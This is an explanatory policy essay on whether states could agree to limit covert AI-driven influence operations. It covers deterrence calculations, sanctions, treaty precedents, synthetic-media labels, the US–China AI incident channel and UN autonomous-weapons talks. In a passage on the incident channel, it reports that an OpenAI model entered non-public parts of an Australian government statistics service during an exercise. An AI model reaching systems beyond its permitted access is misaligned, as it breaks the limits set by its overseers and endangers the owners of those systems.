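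A similar body for persuasive AI would have poorer evidence than chemical investigators, who can test soil and question survivors. Its staff would depend on records that a few companies control and could alter. The body would need a legal right to inspect those records, and companies in every major member state would have to grant it. RAND's design would probably get the most cooperation from Western companies, and Microsoft's would have a better chance of Chinese participation. Under either design, a great power would probably reject a finding against it.

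Analysts from rival countries might still agree on narrower technical questions, such as whether 1,653 accounts have a common operator. A panel with Chinese and American members could examine the same login records and publish any dissent. National loyalties would matter most in judging who paid the operator. An agreement could therefore require each state to investigate and stop any covert operator the panel identified on its territory, without proof that the state was behind it. The Soviet promise of 1933 about groups on Soviet soil similarly avoided the question of control. Such a rule would have required France and Spain to stop the freelancers behind the African pages, but the freelancers' Russian clients could have hired others elsewhere.

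## Making violations costly enough to deter

Burtell and Woodside made a universal moratorium depend on "significant enforcement teeth", but they did not say what penalties or other responses would follow a violation, or who would carry them out. A government considering cheating will weigh how severe these responses would be and how likely it is to face them.

### A single decision to cheat

Suppose that a government has one chance to cheat, which would bring it a gain of 10 in whatever units it cares about. If it weighs only the gain against the penalty, it will comply when

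probability of the penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain

If the probability is 90%, a penalty of about 11 is enough. If it is 10%, the penalty has to be 100.

A penalty is less likely than detection. After somebody notices suspicious accounts, investigators must trace them to the government, and other governments must then act. If each operation has a 50% chance of coming to light, investigators can trace two-thirds of those to a state, and half of the traced cases lead to a penalty, the overall probability is about 17%. The penalty would then have to be about 60 to offset a gain of 10. A severe threat does not help if nobody believes it. A penalty of 1,000 that governments would carry out only once in a thousand cases deters no better than a certain penalty of 1.

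### Cheating year after year

Most governments would choose each year whether to comply or cheat, and the simplest penalty for cheating is to end the agreement. Suppose that complying is worth *c* a year to a government, because its rivals leave its population alone, and that cheating secretly adds *g* a year. Each year, the other governments have a probability *p* of catching a cheat. If they do, they permanently resume their own operations the following year, and the cheat gets no further benefit. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the value to the government today of a benefit of 1 next year.

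A government that always complies gets *c* + *dc* + *d*²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − *d*).

A cheat gets *c* + *g* this year. With probability 1 − *p* it escapes, and next year it is in the same position as before. The total value of cheating, *V*, is therefore

*V* = *c* + *g* + *d*(1 − *p*)*V*, which gives *V* = (*c* + *g*)/(1 − *d* + *dp*)

Compliance pays if *c*/(1 − *d*) is at least as large as *V*. Multiplying out gives

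*c*(1 − *d* + *dp*) ≥ (*c* + *g*)(1 − *d*)

and taking *c*(1 − *d*) from both sides leaves *cdp* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*), or

*p* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*)/(*cd*)

The table shows this calculation for three governments. Its last column adds a 5% chance each year that the others convict a government that has complied.

| Government | *d* | *g* | Yearly chance of catching it needed to deter | The same, with false accusations |
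|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.9 | *c* | 11% | 21% |
| Impatient | 0.7 | *c* | 43% | 53% |
| Impatient, with more to gain | 0.7 | 3*c* | 129% | 149% |

Losing the agreement cannot deter the third government, even if the others are certain to catch it, because it would get 4*c* in its first year of cheating and nothing afterwards, while a lifetime of compliance is worth only about 3.3*c*. This case is realistic. A leader who may lose office next year has a low *d*. A state that already blocks most foreign media gains little from its rivals' restraint, so its *c* is small compared with its *g*.

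To deter such a government, the others would have to add a second penalty. If they have a 20% chance of catching a cheat each year, the second penalty must be worth about 18 years of the agreement's benefits. If the chance is 50%, it must be worth a little over five years.

Wrongful convictions raise the required *p* because an honest government that expects to lose the agreement anyway has less reason to protect it. If *f* is the yearly chance of a wrongful conviction, and *p* includes that chance, the required *p* rises by *f*(1 + *g*/*c*). Wrongful convictions also end agreements directly. With two honest members and a 5% yearly risk for each, the chance that neither is wrongly convicted within ten years is about 36%.

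The drafters could limit the damage by suspending a violator for five years instead of expelling it, but a milder penalty deters less. Without false accusations, the chance of detection needed to deter the patient government would rise from 11% to 27%.

### Whether reassurance would be enough

These calculations assume that a government would like to cheat if it could get away with it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject that assumption for a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at almost every cognitive task. They argue that a state close to winning the race might provoke a pre-emptive attack, lose control of its system, or hand unchecked power to the few people who ran it. They conclude that each state would rather abstain, as long as it believed the other was abstaining too.

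They call this a trust dilemma and contrast it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does. The first column below gives their figures, with the two middle values switched because the order in their printed table contradicts their description. The second column gives invented figures for a prisoner's dilemma.

| Outcome for a state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
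|---|---|---|
| Both states abstain | 10 | 10 |
| It builds and the other abstains | 2 | 12 |
| It abstains and the other builds | 0 | 0 |
| Both states build | 1 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, a state that believes the other will abstain with probability *q* expects 10*q* from abstaining and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from building. It should abstain if *q* is at least 1/9. In the prisoner's dilemma, building is better at every value of *q*, and only a penalty can change that.

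Katzke and Futerman conclude that a ban on superintelligence could survive imperfect verification and would need little enforcement, since the prospect of a conflict might be enough to deter violations. Barnett is less optimistic. He thinks restraint would probably require a credible threat of consequences, and that leaders might be unwilling to commit to the harshest ones. But he also thinks leaders frightened enough to restrain their own developers would probably punish others too. Baker adds that weak monitoring gives a government a reason to cheat before others do. This can happen even in a trust dilemma if the parties begin with little trust.

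Persuasive AI has few of the features that make superintelligence a trust dilemma. A security service that runs fake personas on a small model is in no danger of losing control of it, and nobody is likely to attack the country to stop it. A third danger, that officials who learn to sway foreigners will use the same methods at home, does partly apply, but some governments would regard that as an advantage. Each government therefore does best if it uses persuasive AI and its rivals don't, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

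Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to superintelligence. They expect arms control for general AI to fail because harmful uses are so hard to separate from ordinary ones. They treat superintelligence as an exception because the project would be huge and no economy would depend on it until it was finished. Neither reason applies to persuasive models, which are small and already in everyday use.

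Burtell and Woodside describe a danger that all countries might share. If systems more persuasive than 99% of people spread without regulation, human beliefs could follow those of machines, and people could lose some control over their future. The best models have probably passed that threshold in single text conversations, since they outperformed champion debaters in the 2026 experiments. The predicted loss of control has not visibly followed, perhaps because the effects of one conversation fade. Even if the danger grew, it would come from countless systems in daily use, and each government could tell itself that one more secret operation made no difference, even if none wanted the combined result.

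Reassurance would still have some value, because governments that run operations in response to a rival's, as the Pentagon said it did over Covid, might stop if they were confident that the rival had stopped. Other governments would stop only if they feared a penalty.

### Exposure, sanctions and bans

Nobody can arrest a state, so other governments would have to impose the penalties, and each penalty costs them something.

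| Penalty | Who can impose it | Main cost to them |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Companies, researchers, journalists, governments | May reveal sources |
| Sanctions on people and firms | Any government; the EU if all its members agree | Usually small |
| Bans on media and apps | Any government with power over its networks | Retaliation, and objections on free speech |
| Chip export controls | Mainly the US, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Lost sales and retaliation |
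| Countermeasures | The injured state; the role of others is disputed | Legal responsibility if the accusation is wrong |
| Security Council measures | Nine of its 15 members, if no permanent member objects | Depends on the measure |
| Force | States with the military means | Deaths and a risk of war |

The usual response to influence operations has been to expose them. Exposure can make a government abandon a method that has become embarrassing, but Russia's Doppelganger operation, which imitates the websites of Western news organisations, has continued despite years of publicity. Publicity may even help the operators. In a discussion with Lawfare about the internal documents of a Kremlin-linked project, disinformation researcher Thomas Rid described a feedback loop in which outsiders' belief in a huge threat helps create a significant one. A contractor that has to show its client results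 can present alarmed foreign headlines as proof of success.

The Social Design Agency, the Moscow company believed to be behind Doppelganger, is a good test of sanctions because three authorities have imposed them on it. The EU sanctioned it in the summer of 2023, the United States in March 2024 and Britain that October, according to The Record's *UK sanctions Russians over anti-Ukrainian disinformation campaigns*. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates that the company's adverts drew over 123,000 clicks and earned Meta at least $338,000 in the EU alone after the EU sanctioned it, based on leaked screenshots from its advertising accounts and more than 8,000 adverts detected earlier.

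In May 2026 Britain added 49 of the agency's staff to its sanctions list, including writers, translators and video makers. The UK government's *UK targets hostile and heinous Russian activity with latest sanctions* also accused the agency of planning campaigns to help pro-Russian figures gain power in Armenia, almost certainly on orders from Russia's presidential administration. In November the EU listed the agency again, along with 24 employees, under newer rules against Russian "hybrid" activities, as the Kyiv Independent's *EU sanctions Kremlin troll factory, hacker group in new push* reported.

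An EU sanctions listing freezes a person's assets in the EU, forbids EU citizens and companies to give them money, and bars them from entering the EU, according to *Russian hybrid threats*, an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). This would hurt a businessman with a villa in France much more than a translator who lives and shops in Moscow. Naming junior staff might still discourage skilled people from taking such jobs, but there is no good evidence yet that it does.

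The EU created these rules in October 2024. They covered 80 people when ministers extended them until October 2027, citing continued and intensified Russian activity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions for Russia-linked hybrid threats to 2027*. LB.ua's *ЄС запровадив санкції проти 30 росіян та двох організацій за пропаганду* (2026) reported a total of 111 people and 21 organisations after the November round. The growing list and growing activity show that several years of sanctions did not stop the conduct, though Russia might have done even more without them.

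The rules also cover Russian activity against countries outside the EU, so the EU could punish an operation against a state too small to do so itself. They require no international finding of guilt, which makes them quick to apply but increases the risk of mistakes. Britain's announcement stated as fact that Russia's presidential administration directs ANO Dialog, but did not set out the evidence. This was a stronger claim than Meta had made about the organisation.

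Criminal charges have a higher standard of proof, and defendants abroad are hard to bring to trial. In 2018 American prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three companies over interference in the 2016 election. None of the 13 has stood trial. One company sent lawyers to court, and in 2020 prosecutors dropped the charges against it, partly because it could have used the trial to learn about American methods.

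A media ban takes away a state's audience rather than its money. The EU's 2022 ban took RT and Sputnik off European television, but it has worked less well online, where copies of banned sites can appear at new addresses and networks such as Pravda republish material from Russian state media. After the EU banned four more outlets, Russia retaliated in June 2024 by blocking 81 European ones.

Governments could penalize a country that violates the agreement by banning its AI assistants and social platforms. In June 2020, after a deadly clash on the Chinese border, India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, which had around 200 million users there. India did this almost overnight, without asking an international body. The ban caused Chinese companies real losses, though it did not settle the border dispute.

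The threat of such a ban would most deter states whose assistants are most popular abroad. It would do little to deter a government that relies on fake accounts and downloaded models.

Chip export controls have different weaknesses. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with help from allies that make chipmaking equipment. Losing access to new chips would not stop a persuasion project that needs only a handful, so the controls could only punish a violator by harming its AI industry as a whole. The United States cannot threaten China with restrictions that are already in place, although it could offer to relax them in return for compliance. China could respond to the controls by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025. And because no comparable coalition could cut off the United States' access to chips, China would have little reason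 to accept a treaty that relied on this penalty.

### Countermeasures, the Security Council and force

International law already lets a state respond to unfriendly behaviour in ways that break none of its obligations, such as expelling diplomats. President Obama expelled 35 Russians in December 2016 over interference in that year's election. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Russia had tried to influence the 2020 election too.

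A countermeasure goes further, because it would be illegal if it were not a response to another state's illegal act. The injured state might, for example, stop honouring part of a trade agreement. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions in 2001. The injured state must first call on the other to stop. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force, must aim to restore compliance rather than to punish, and must end when the violation does. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country has itself broken the law.

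Covert persuasion is probably lawful in most cases today, so states mostly cannot respond to it with countermeasures. A treaty prohibiting it would allow them to, which may be the treaty's most practical contribution to enforcement. But small states would need help, and governments disagree about whether states that are not the victim may join in countermeasures. Estonia argued in 2019 that they may, while France took the opposite view.

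The victim might want to retaliate in kind by persuading the violator's voters. This would arguably be proportionate, but it would mislead people who had done nothing wrong. It would also have little effect on a country that blocks foreign platforms or does not hold real elections.

The UN Security Council can order sanctions that every state must apply, or authorise force, if it finds a threat to peace. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto such a decision, even one about its own conduct. The Council has acted against weaker states, imposing heavy sanctions on North Korea from 2006 onwards, but its members have become less united even there. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions, which ended the panel's work.

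The most extreme proposal comes from the debate on superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes such systems would probably kill everyone, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments enforcing a halt should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Katzke and Futerman quote this as an example of enforcement they expect to be unnecessary. Barnett thinks military force might be needed in extreme cases and compares it with the most drastic efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

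Bombing a data centre would be far out of proportion to the threat from a system that shifts opinions by a few points for a few months, whatever the merits of doing so to stop one that could end human life. A strike would kill people and could start a war between nuclear powers. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and persuasion is not an armed attack. Destroying the data centre would also interrupt hospitals, banks and other innocent users, while the security service could carry on with a copy of its model.

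No government would believe a threat to go to war over a chatbot, because even a nerve gas attack has drawn only a limited military response. In April 2017, after such an attack killed more than 80 people in Syria, the United States fired 59 missiles at a single airbase in one night.

### How treaties with and without enforcement have fared

Treaties in other fields give some idea of how much enforcement matters. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment and other subjects mostly had no measurable effect.

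Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more effective. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This is a problem for an agreement on persuasive AI, because governments would accept those procedures most readily.

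Some treaties may even have done harm. The study linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that violations will have few consequences for them. If a ban on persuasive AI carried no penalties, governments could sign it for the same reason.

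The finding on enforcement deserves some caution because governments may agree to penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. If so, that intention would explain compliance that the review attributes to penalties. The review also covered only treaties with more than two members, so it left out the American and Soviet missile agreements, which are among the best examples of rivals restraining themselves. Those agreements had no outside enforcer, but each side could build more missiles if the other cheated.

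Trade treaties can rely on a similar exchange. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, which compares several kinds of treaty, notes that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) trade concessions and can bring claims against a member that breaks its promises. If that member loses and still does not comply, the winner may withdraw concessions of its own. In 2004 the EU began imposing tariffs on American goods after the WTO ruled against an American tax break for exporters, and Congress repealed the tax break within the year. Human rights treaties have no such exchange, because one state loses little when another mistreats its own citizens.

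An agreement on persuasion could gain this strength by making a trade benefit depend on compliance, as Britain did in 1921. The loss of the agreement alone could never deter the impatient government, because the required chance of catching a violation would be an impossible 129%. If the government also lost a trade benefit worth 5*c* a year, the required chance would fall to about 21%. But a false accusation would then disrupt trade as well. Enforcement through trade also depends on the great powers. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges.

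The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows how a ban without inspections can fail. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union had no way to check this, and Soviet scientists later recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too.

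Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes agreement on new obligations as unlikely in the present political climate. The convention lets members complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022 over alleged American military biological work in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation. The procedure mainly gave Russia a way to repeat an accusation that its state media had been spreading for years.

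The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger powers on paper. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the accused has no right to refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member has ever demanded such an inspection. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand to inspect its own laboratories in return. All three worries would be greater with persuasive AI, because an operator can delete a model before inspectors arrive.

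The convention's penalties have also been mild. After investigators blamed Syria's air force for chemical attacks, the other members voted 87 to 15 in April 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its vote. Syria remained a member and kept Russia's protection. Since several years of investigating chemical attacks led only to this suspension, a covert chatbot campaign is unlikely to bring a much harsher penalty.

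Countries can fail to agree even on naming a violator. The 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final text, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. According to The Diplomatic Insight's *UN Meeting on Nuclear Arms Control Ends in Failure*, negotiators had already removed a reference to Iran's alleged non-compliance because several countries objected. The draft also lost its passages on North Korea's weapons. These conferences decide by consensus, so a single country's objection can keep a violator from being named.

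### States that never join

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. A government that does not join would not breach the treaty by running a covert campaign, so members would gain no new right to take countermeasures against it. They could still expel its diplomats or freeze its officials' assets.

Baker argues that states outside an AI agreement would have to be cautious, technologically behind, deterred or blocked in some other way. Few governments are cautious about influence operations, and a government that downloads an open-weight model will not be far behind. By contrast, the nuclear non-proliferation system has survived with five states outside every treaty, by Baker's count, partly because most countries could not build a bomb quickly.

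States that never join also weaken the agreement among its members. If they run half of all hostile campaigns, each member gains only half as much from its rivals' restraint. This halves *c* in the earlier calculation and so doubles the required chance of catching a cheat, from 11% to 22% for the patient government and from 43% to 86% for the impatient one.

Members could also evade the treaty by hiring firms in countries that haven't joined. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that companies selling synthetic DNA in an unregulated country can become a safe haven for buyers everywhere, and firms that sell influence could do the same. The treaty could hold members responsible for campaigns they buy abroad, but enforcing this would still require evidence of the purchase.

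The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members. Joining became more attractive as more countries joined, and eventually every state did. Members of a persuasion agreement could similarly close their markets to AI services from non-members. That might bring in a country with a large AI industry if most of its customers lived in member states, but Iran or North Korea would lose almost nothing by staying out.

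The Security Council could bind all states at once. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every state, whatever treaties it had signed, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every country to shut down firms that sell covert AI campaigns. The five permanent members might agree to that more easily than to limits on their own security services, which Resolution 1540 also did not restrict.

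## Agreements that ask for less than a moratorium

A government that refuses to give up persuasive AI might still give up some uses of it, or agree to warn others when something goes wrong. States could require labels on synthetic media, meaning pictures, sound, video or text that AI has produced or altered. They could ban AI-run fake personas in foreign elections, or forged official messages during military crises. They could also set up a channel for reporting incidents. Alternatively, a group of willing states could declare a moratorium among themselves.

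| Agreement | Is the prohibited act clear? | Trust needed | Can others see a breach? | Penalty that would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on synthetic media | Yes for invented video, no for edited text | Little | Often if the publisher is known, rarely if not | Fines and removal under national law |
| No covert AI personas in foreign elections | Mostly | Some | The accounts often, the government behind them seldom | Several times the gain, because many violators would escape |
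| No forged messages in military crises | Yes, if limited to impersonating officials | Some | The forgery soon, its author perhaps never | Possibly none, if the forgery succeeds |
| Incident channel | Not until the parties define an incident | Little | Only if an unreported incident comes to light | Loss of the channel, for accidents |
| Moratorium among willing states | No clearer than in a universal one | A lot among members | Not for small hidden models | More than loss of the agreement |

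Labels and the incident channel need the least trust, but they would also do the least to stop a government from covertly persuading foreigners.

### Labels on synthetic media

In Modern Diplomacy's *Countering AI-Driven Disinformation*, Sophie Kent, a cadet at the US Air Force Academy, proposes a treaty that would require a standard label on all AI-generated or AI-altered material meant for the public. States would have to pass laws punishing officials, contractors and private actors who spread such material unlabeled. States that didn't would face diplomatic pressure, sanctions or tariffs. Kent takes the idea of punishing individuals from the Geneva Conventions, which hold soldiers responsible for their own violations.

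An agreement to require labels on AI-made material would need little trust between states, because each would police people on its own territory, and some already want to. China has required labels since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act includes a similar duty for deepfakes. A prosecutor would have to show that AI had made the material and that the label was missing, but not that the material was false or that a foreign state had paid for it.

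The word "altered" would be too broad, though. Phones sharpen photographs with AI, and many people let a chatbot correct their grammar. If all of that needed a label, readers would soon ignore labels. The drafters could limit the duty to realistic pictures, sound and video of things that never happened, but this would leave out text and therefore most chatbot persuasion.

A security service that conceals its role will not label its posts, and its own government will not prosecute it. Kent concedes that some states may refuse to join and relies on monitoring and credible consequences to deal with them. A better reply is that labels still work on those who publish openly, such as political parties and advertisers, even though they are as weak as watermarks against covert operators. But labels would do little to reduce persuasion, since the chatbot in Chen and colleagues' survey was just as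 persuasive when it introduced itself as an AI.

### Fake voters in foreign elections

> No party shall use AI to run accounts that pose as residents of another state in order to influence an election there, or knowingly let anyone do so from its territory.

This clause is narrower than a ban on all covert use abroad. It does not cover slanted national AI assistants, articles written to contaminate training data, or research institutes with real employees and a hidden sponsor. But investigators have less to prove. They must show that the account holder is fictitious, that AI ran the account, and where the operator was. They need not show that a government ordered the operation, only that it knew and did nothing. A formal notice from the victim could establish that the government knew.

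The drafters might do better to leave AI out of the clause. A paid employee who poses as a voter does the same kind of harm, and if the clause covered only AI, an operator could claim that people had written the posts.

Authoritarian governments could fairly object that they would be giving up a useful tool and getting nothing back, because they hold no competitive elections for foreigners to disrupt. To give them something in return, the clause could forbid states from posing as another state's citizens at any time and on any subject. China might value that, given the CIA's campaign on Chinese social media, and Russia has publicly offered a much broader promise since 2017. The United States would give up more under the wider clause, which would have prohibited the Pentagon's impersonation of Filipinos. That might matter less to Washington now that the Pentagon's contractors seem to prefer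 adverts.

Enforcement would still not be easy, because penalties would have to be heavy. In the earlier example, a cheat had about a 17% chance of being penalised, so a gain of 10 required a penalty of 60. If the duty to stop operators on one's own territory allowed investigators to attribute 90% of exposed operations to a state, up from two-thirds, the required penalty would fall to about 44.

### Forged messages in a military crisis

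In March 2022 hackers used a Ukrainian television channel's website to post a fake video in which President Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. The fake was crude, and Zelensky rejected it in his own video the same day. A better forgery could do far more damage if it reached a leader who had only minutes to decide whether an attack was under way.

Few governments would agree to stop deceiving an enemy altogether. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists misinformation among the lawful ruses of war. A ban would therefore have to allow ordinary battlefield deception and cover only messages that falsely appear to come from another state's leaders, commanders or warning systems. Such impersonation is a clear-cut act, and the state whose leader was impersonated would know at once that the message was false.

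A promise not to use forgeries is unlikely to restrain a government that expects one to win or prevent a war, and no later penalty could reverse the result. The best protection is to make the forgery fail. If two governments have a line that both can authenticate, a leader who receives an alarming video can ask the supposed speaker about it. China's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that China and the United States would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An authenticated line would help even if neither side promised not to forge anything, and would also work against forgeries by third parties.

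A commentary by Vatikiotis in the South China Morning Post proposes something broader, a treaty to protect reliable information. According to a summary by Lebanon24, it begins with an incident that media reports placed in September 2026. An analyst at the American special operations command for the Pacific asked a chatbot to examine the cargo list of a Chinese ship near Iran. The chatbot wrongly linked the goods to a nuclear weapons programme, and the claim entered an intelligence report used to prepare an operation against the ship. Aircraft had taken off and troops were getting ready to board before anyone noticed the mistake.

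If these reports are accurate, the Americans misled themselves and nobody was trying to deceive anyone, so a ban on forged messages would not have covered the incident. Vatikiotis wants states to adopt common rules for checking the information their institutions use in military decisions, and such rules might have helped. But a government can adopt them alone, and has every reason to. The wider aim of protecting reliable information would face the same difficulty as the 1936 broadcasting convention's rule against false statements, since somebody would have to decide what was true.

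### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments have made the most progress on the incident channel. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, Taiwan's United Daily News reported. Later that month, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

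The Chinese and American accounts use different names for the subject. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the usual term, "AI". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because President Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. In both accounts the dialogue is about risks and benefits, so the difference in names has not yet mattered.

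A bigger problem is that neither government has publicly said what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted this at the time, and *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it was still true on the eve of the November summit. The governments also haven't announced who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971. They promised to notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if an unexplained incident might involve a nuclear detonation, whenever either event could create a risk of nuclear war.

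The channel is best suited to reporting accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. The channel needs little enforcement for such accidents because either government would want to report one rather than risk the other mistaking it for an attack and retaliating.

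A hotline works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Agreeing in writing which events require a call, and sending regular test messages, would make refusal less likely, and a hotline that sometimes fails is still better than none. But a government secretly persuading foreign voters has no reason to report itself, so for influence operations the hotline would mainly let the targeted government ask questions, such as whether Beijing knew anything about a campaign running on a Chinese model.

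Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

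Bessent then told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that a day earlier he had told the other summit leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. United Daily News gives 27 November as the date of the next dialogue.

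Persuasion is not on the announced agenda. The Straits Times' preview lists hacking, bioweapons, out-of-control agents, military use and mass surveillance as the risks of shared concern, and Bessent did not add influence operations. This may be because both governments have reasons to keep influencing foreign opinion, whereas neither wants its own AI agents to run out of control. The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough for either side to raise persuasion later. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called any arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

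### Forums at the United Nations

Every UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 along with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The dialogue is a yearly meeting for exchanging views and cannot adopt binding rules. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without recommending policies. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections.

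Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so an army's influence campaign might fall outside their remit even if it used the same chatbot as a civilian ministry. The panel could still help by assessing whether repeated conversations with a chatbot have lasting effects, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Governments would find it easier to discuss the danger if an international group had estimated its size.

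The UN's members have long disagreed about what AI diplomacy is for. Renata Dwan said on Global Dispatches that Western governments and campaigners first treated AI mainly as a human rights issue, while developing countries wanted to talk about access, skills and economic growth. China has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, and the United States has rejected regulation through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. A proposal on persuasion would therefore have to get past a dispute over which forum should consider it.

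### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running AI negotiation at the UN concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

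In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Its chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the report described the weapons, confirmed that the laws of war applied to them, and required human judgement and control (automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

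Reaching agreement required concessions to Russia, the United States and some others, which had insisted on changes to widely supported passages, according to Human Rights Watch. The final text dropped references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethics, and to whether their behaviour was predictable or traceable. It also covered only the laws of war, while earlier drafts had covered all international law. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

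By then, seventy members, more than half, supported negotiations on binding rules. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Campaigners wanted the review conference in November to order negotiations on a protocol within a year. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), they accused some states of using the consensus rule to block progress. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

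Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules for killer robots, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia's procedural objections forced several meetings to be cancelled. On 21 November, the conference agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. The experts will recommend whether it should be binding, so a treaty remains possible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

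### What the weapons talks suggest about persuasion

Governments spent twelve years on autonomous weapons before they agreed on a basic description. At the same pace, talks on persuasive AI that began in 2027 would reach that stage in about 2039, and persuasion is harder to define. A clear definition also did not produce a ban, because the main objectors understood the weapons and wanted to keep them. Several of the same governments have run covert influence operations, and under a consensus rule each could block a ban on those operations too.

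Checking whether a weapon is autonomous is also harder than defining autonomous weapons. The same drone may choose its own targets or wait for a human operator, depending on its software. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. Outsiders watching a network of fake accounts likewise struggle to tell how much of the work AI did.

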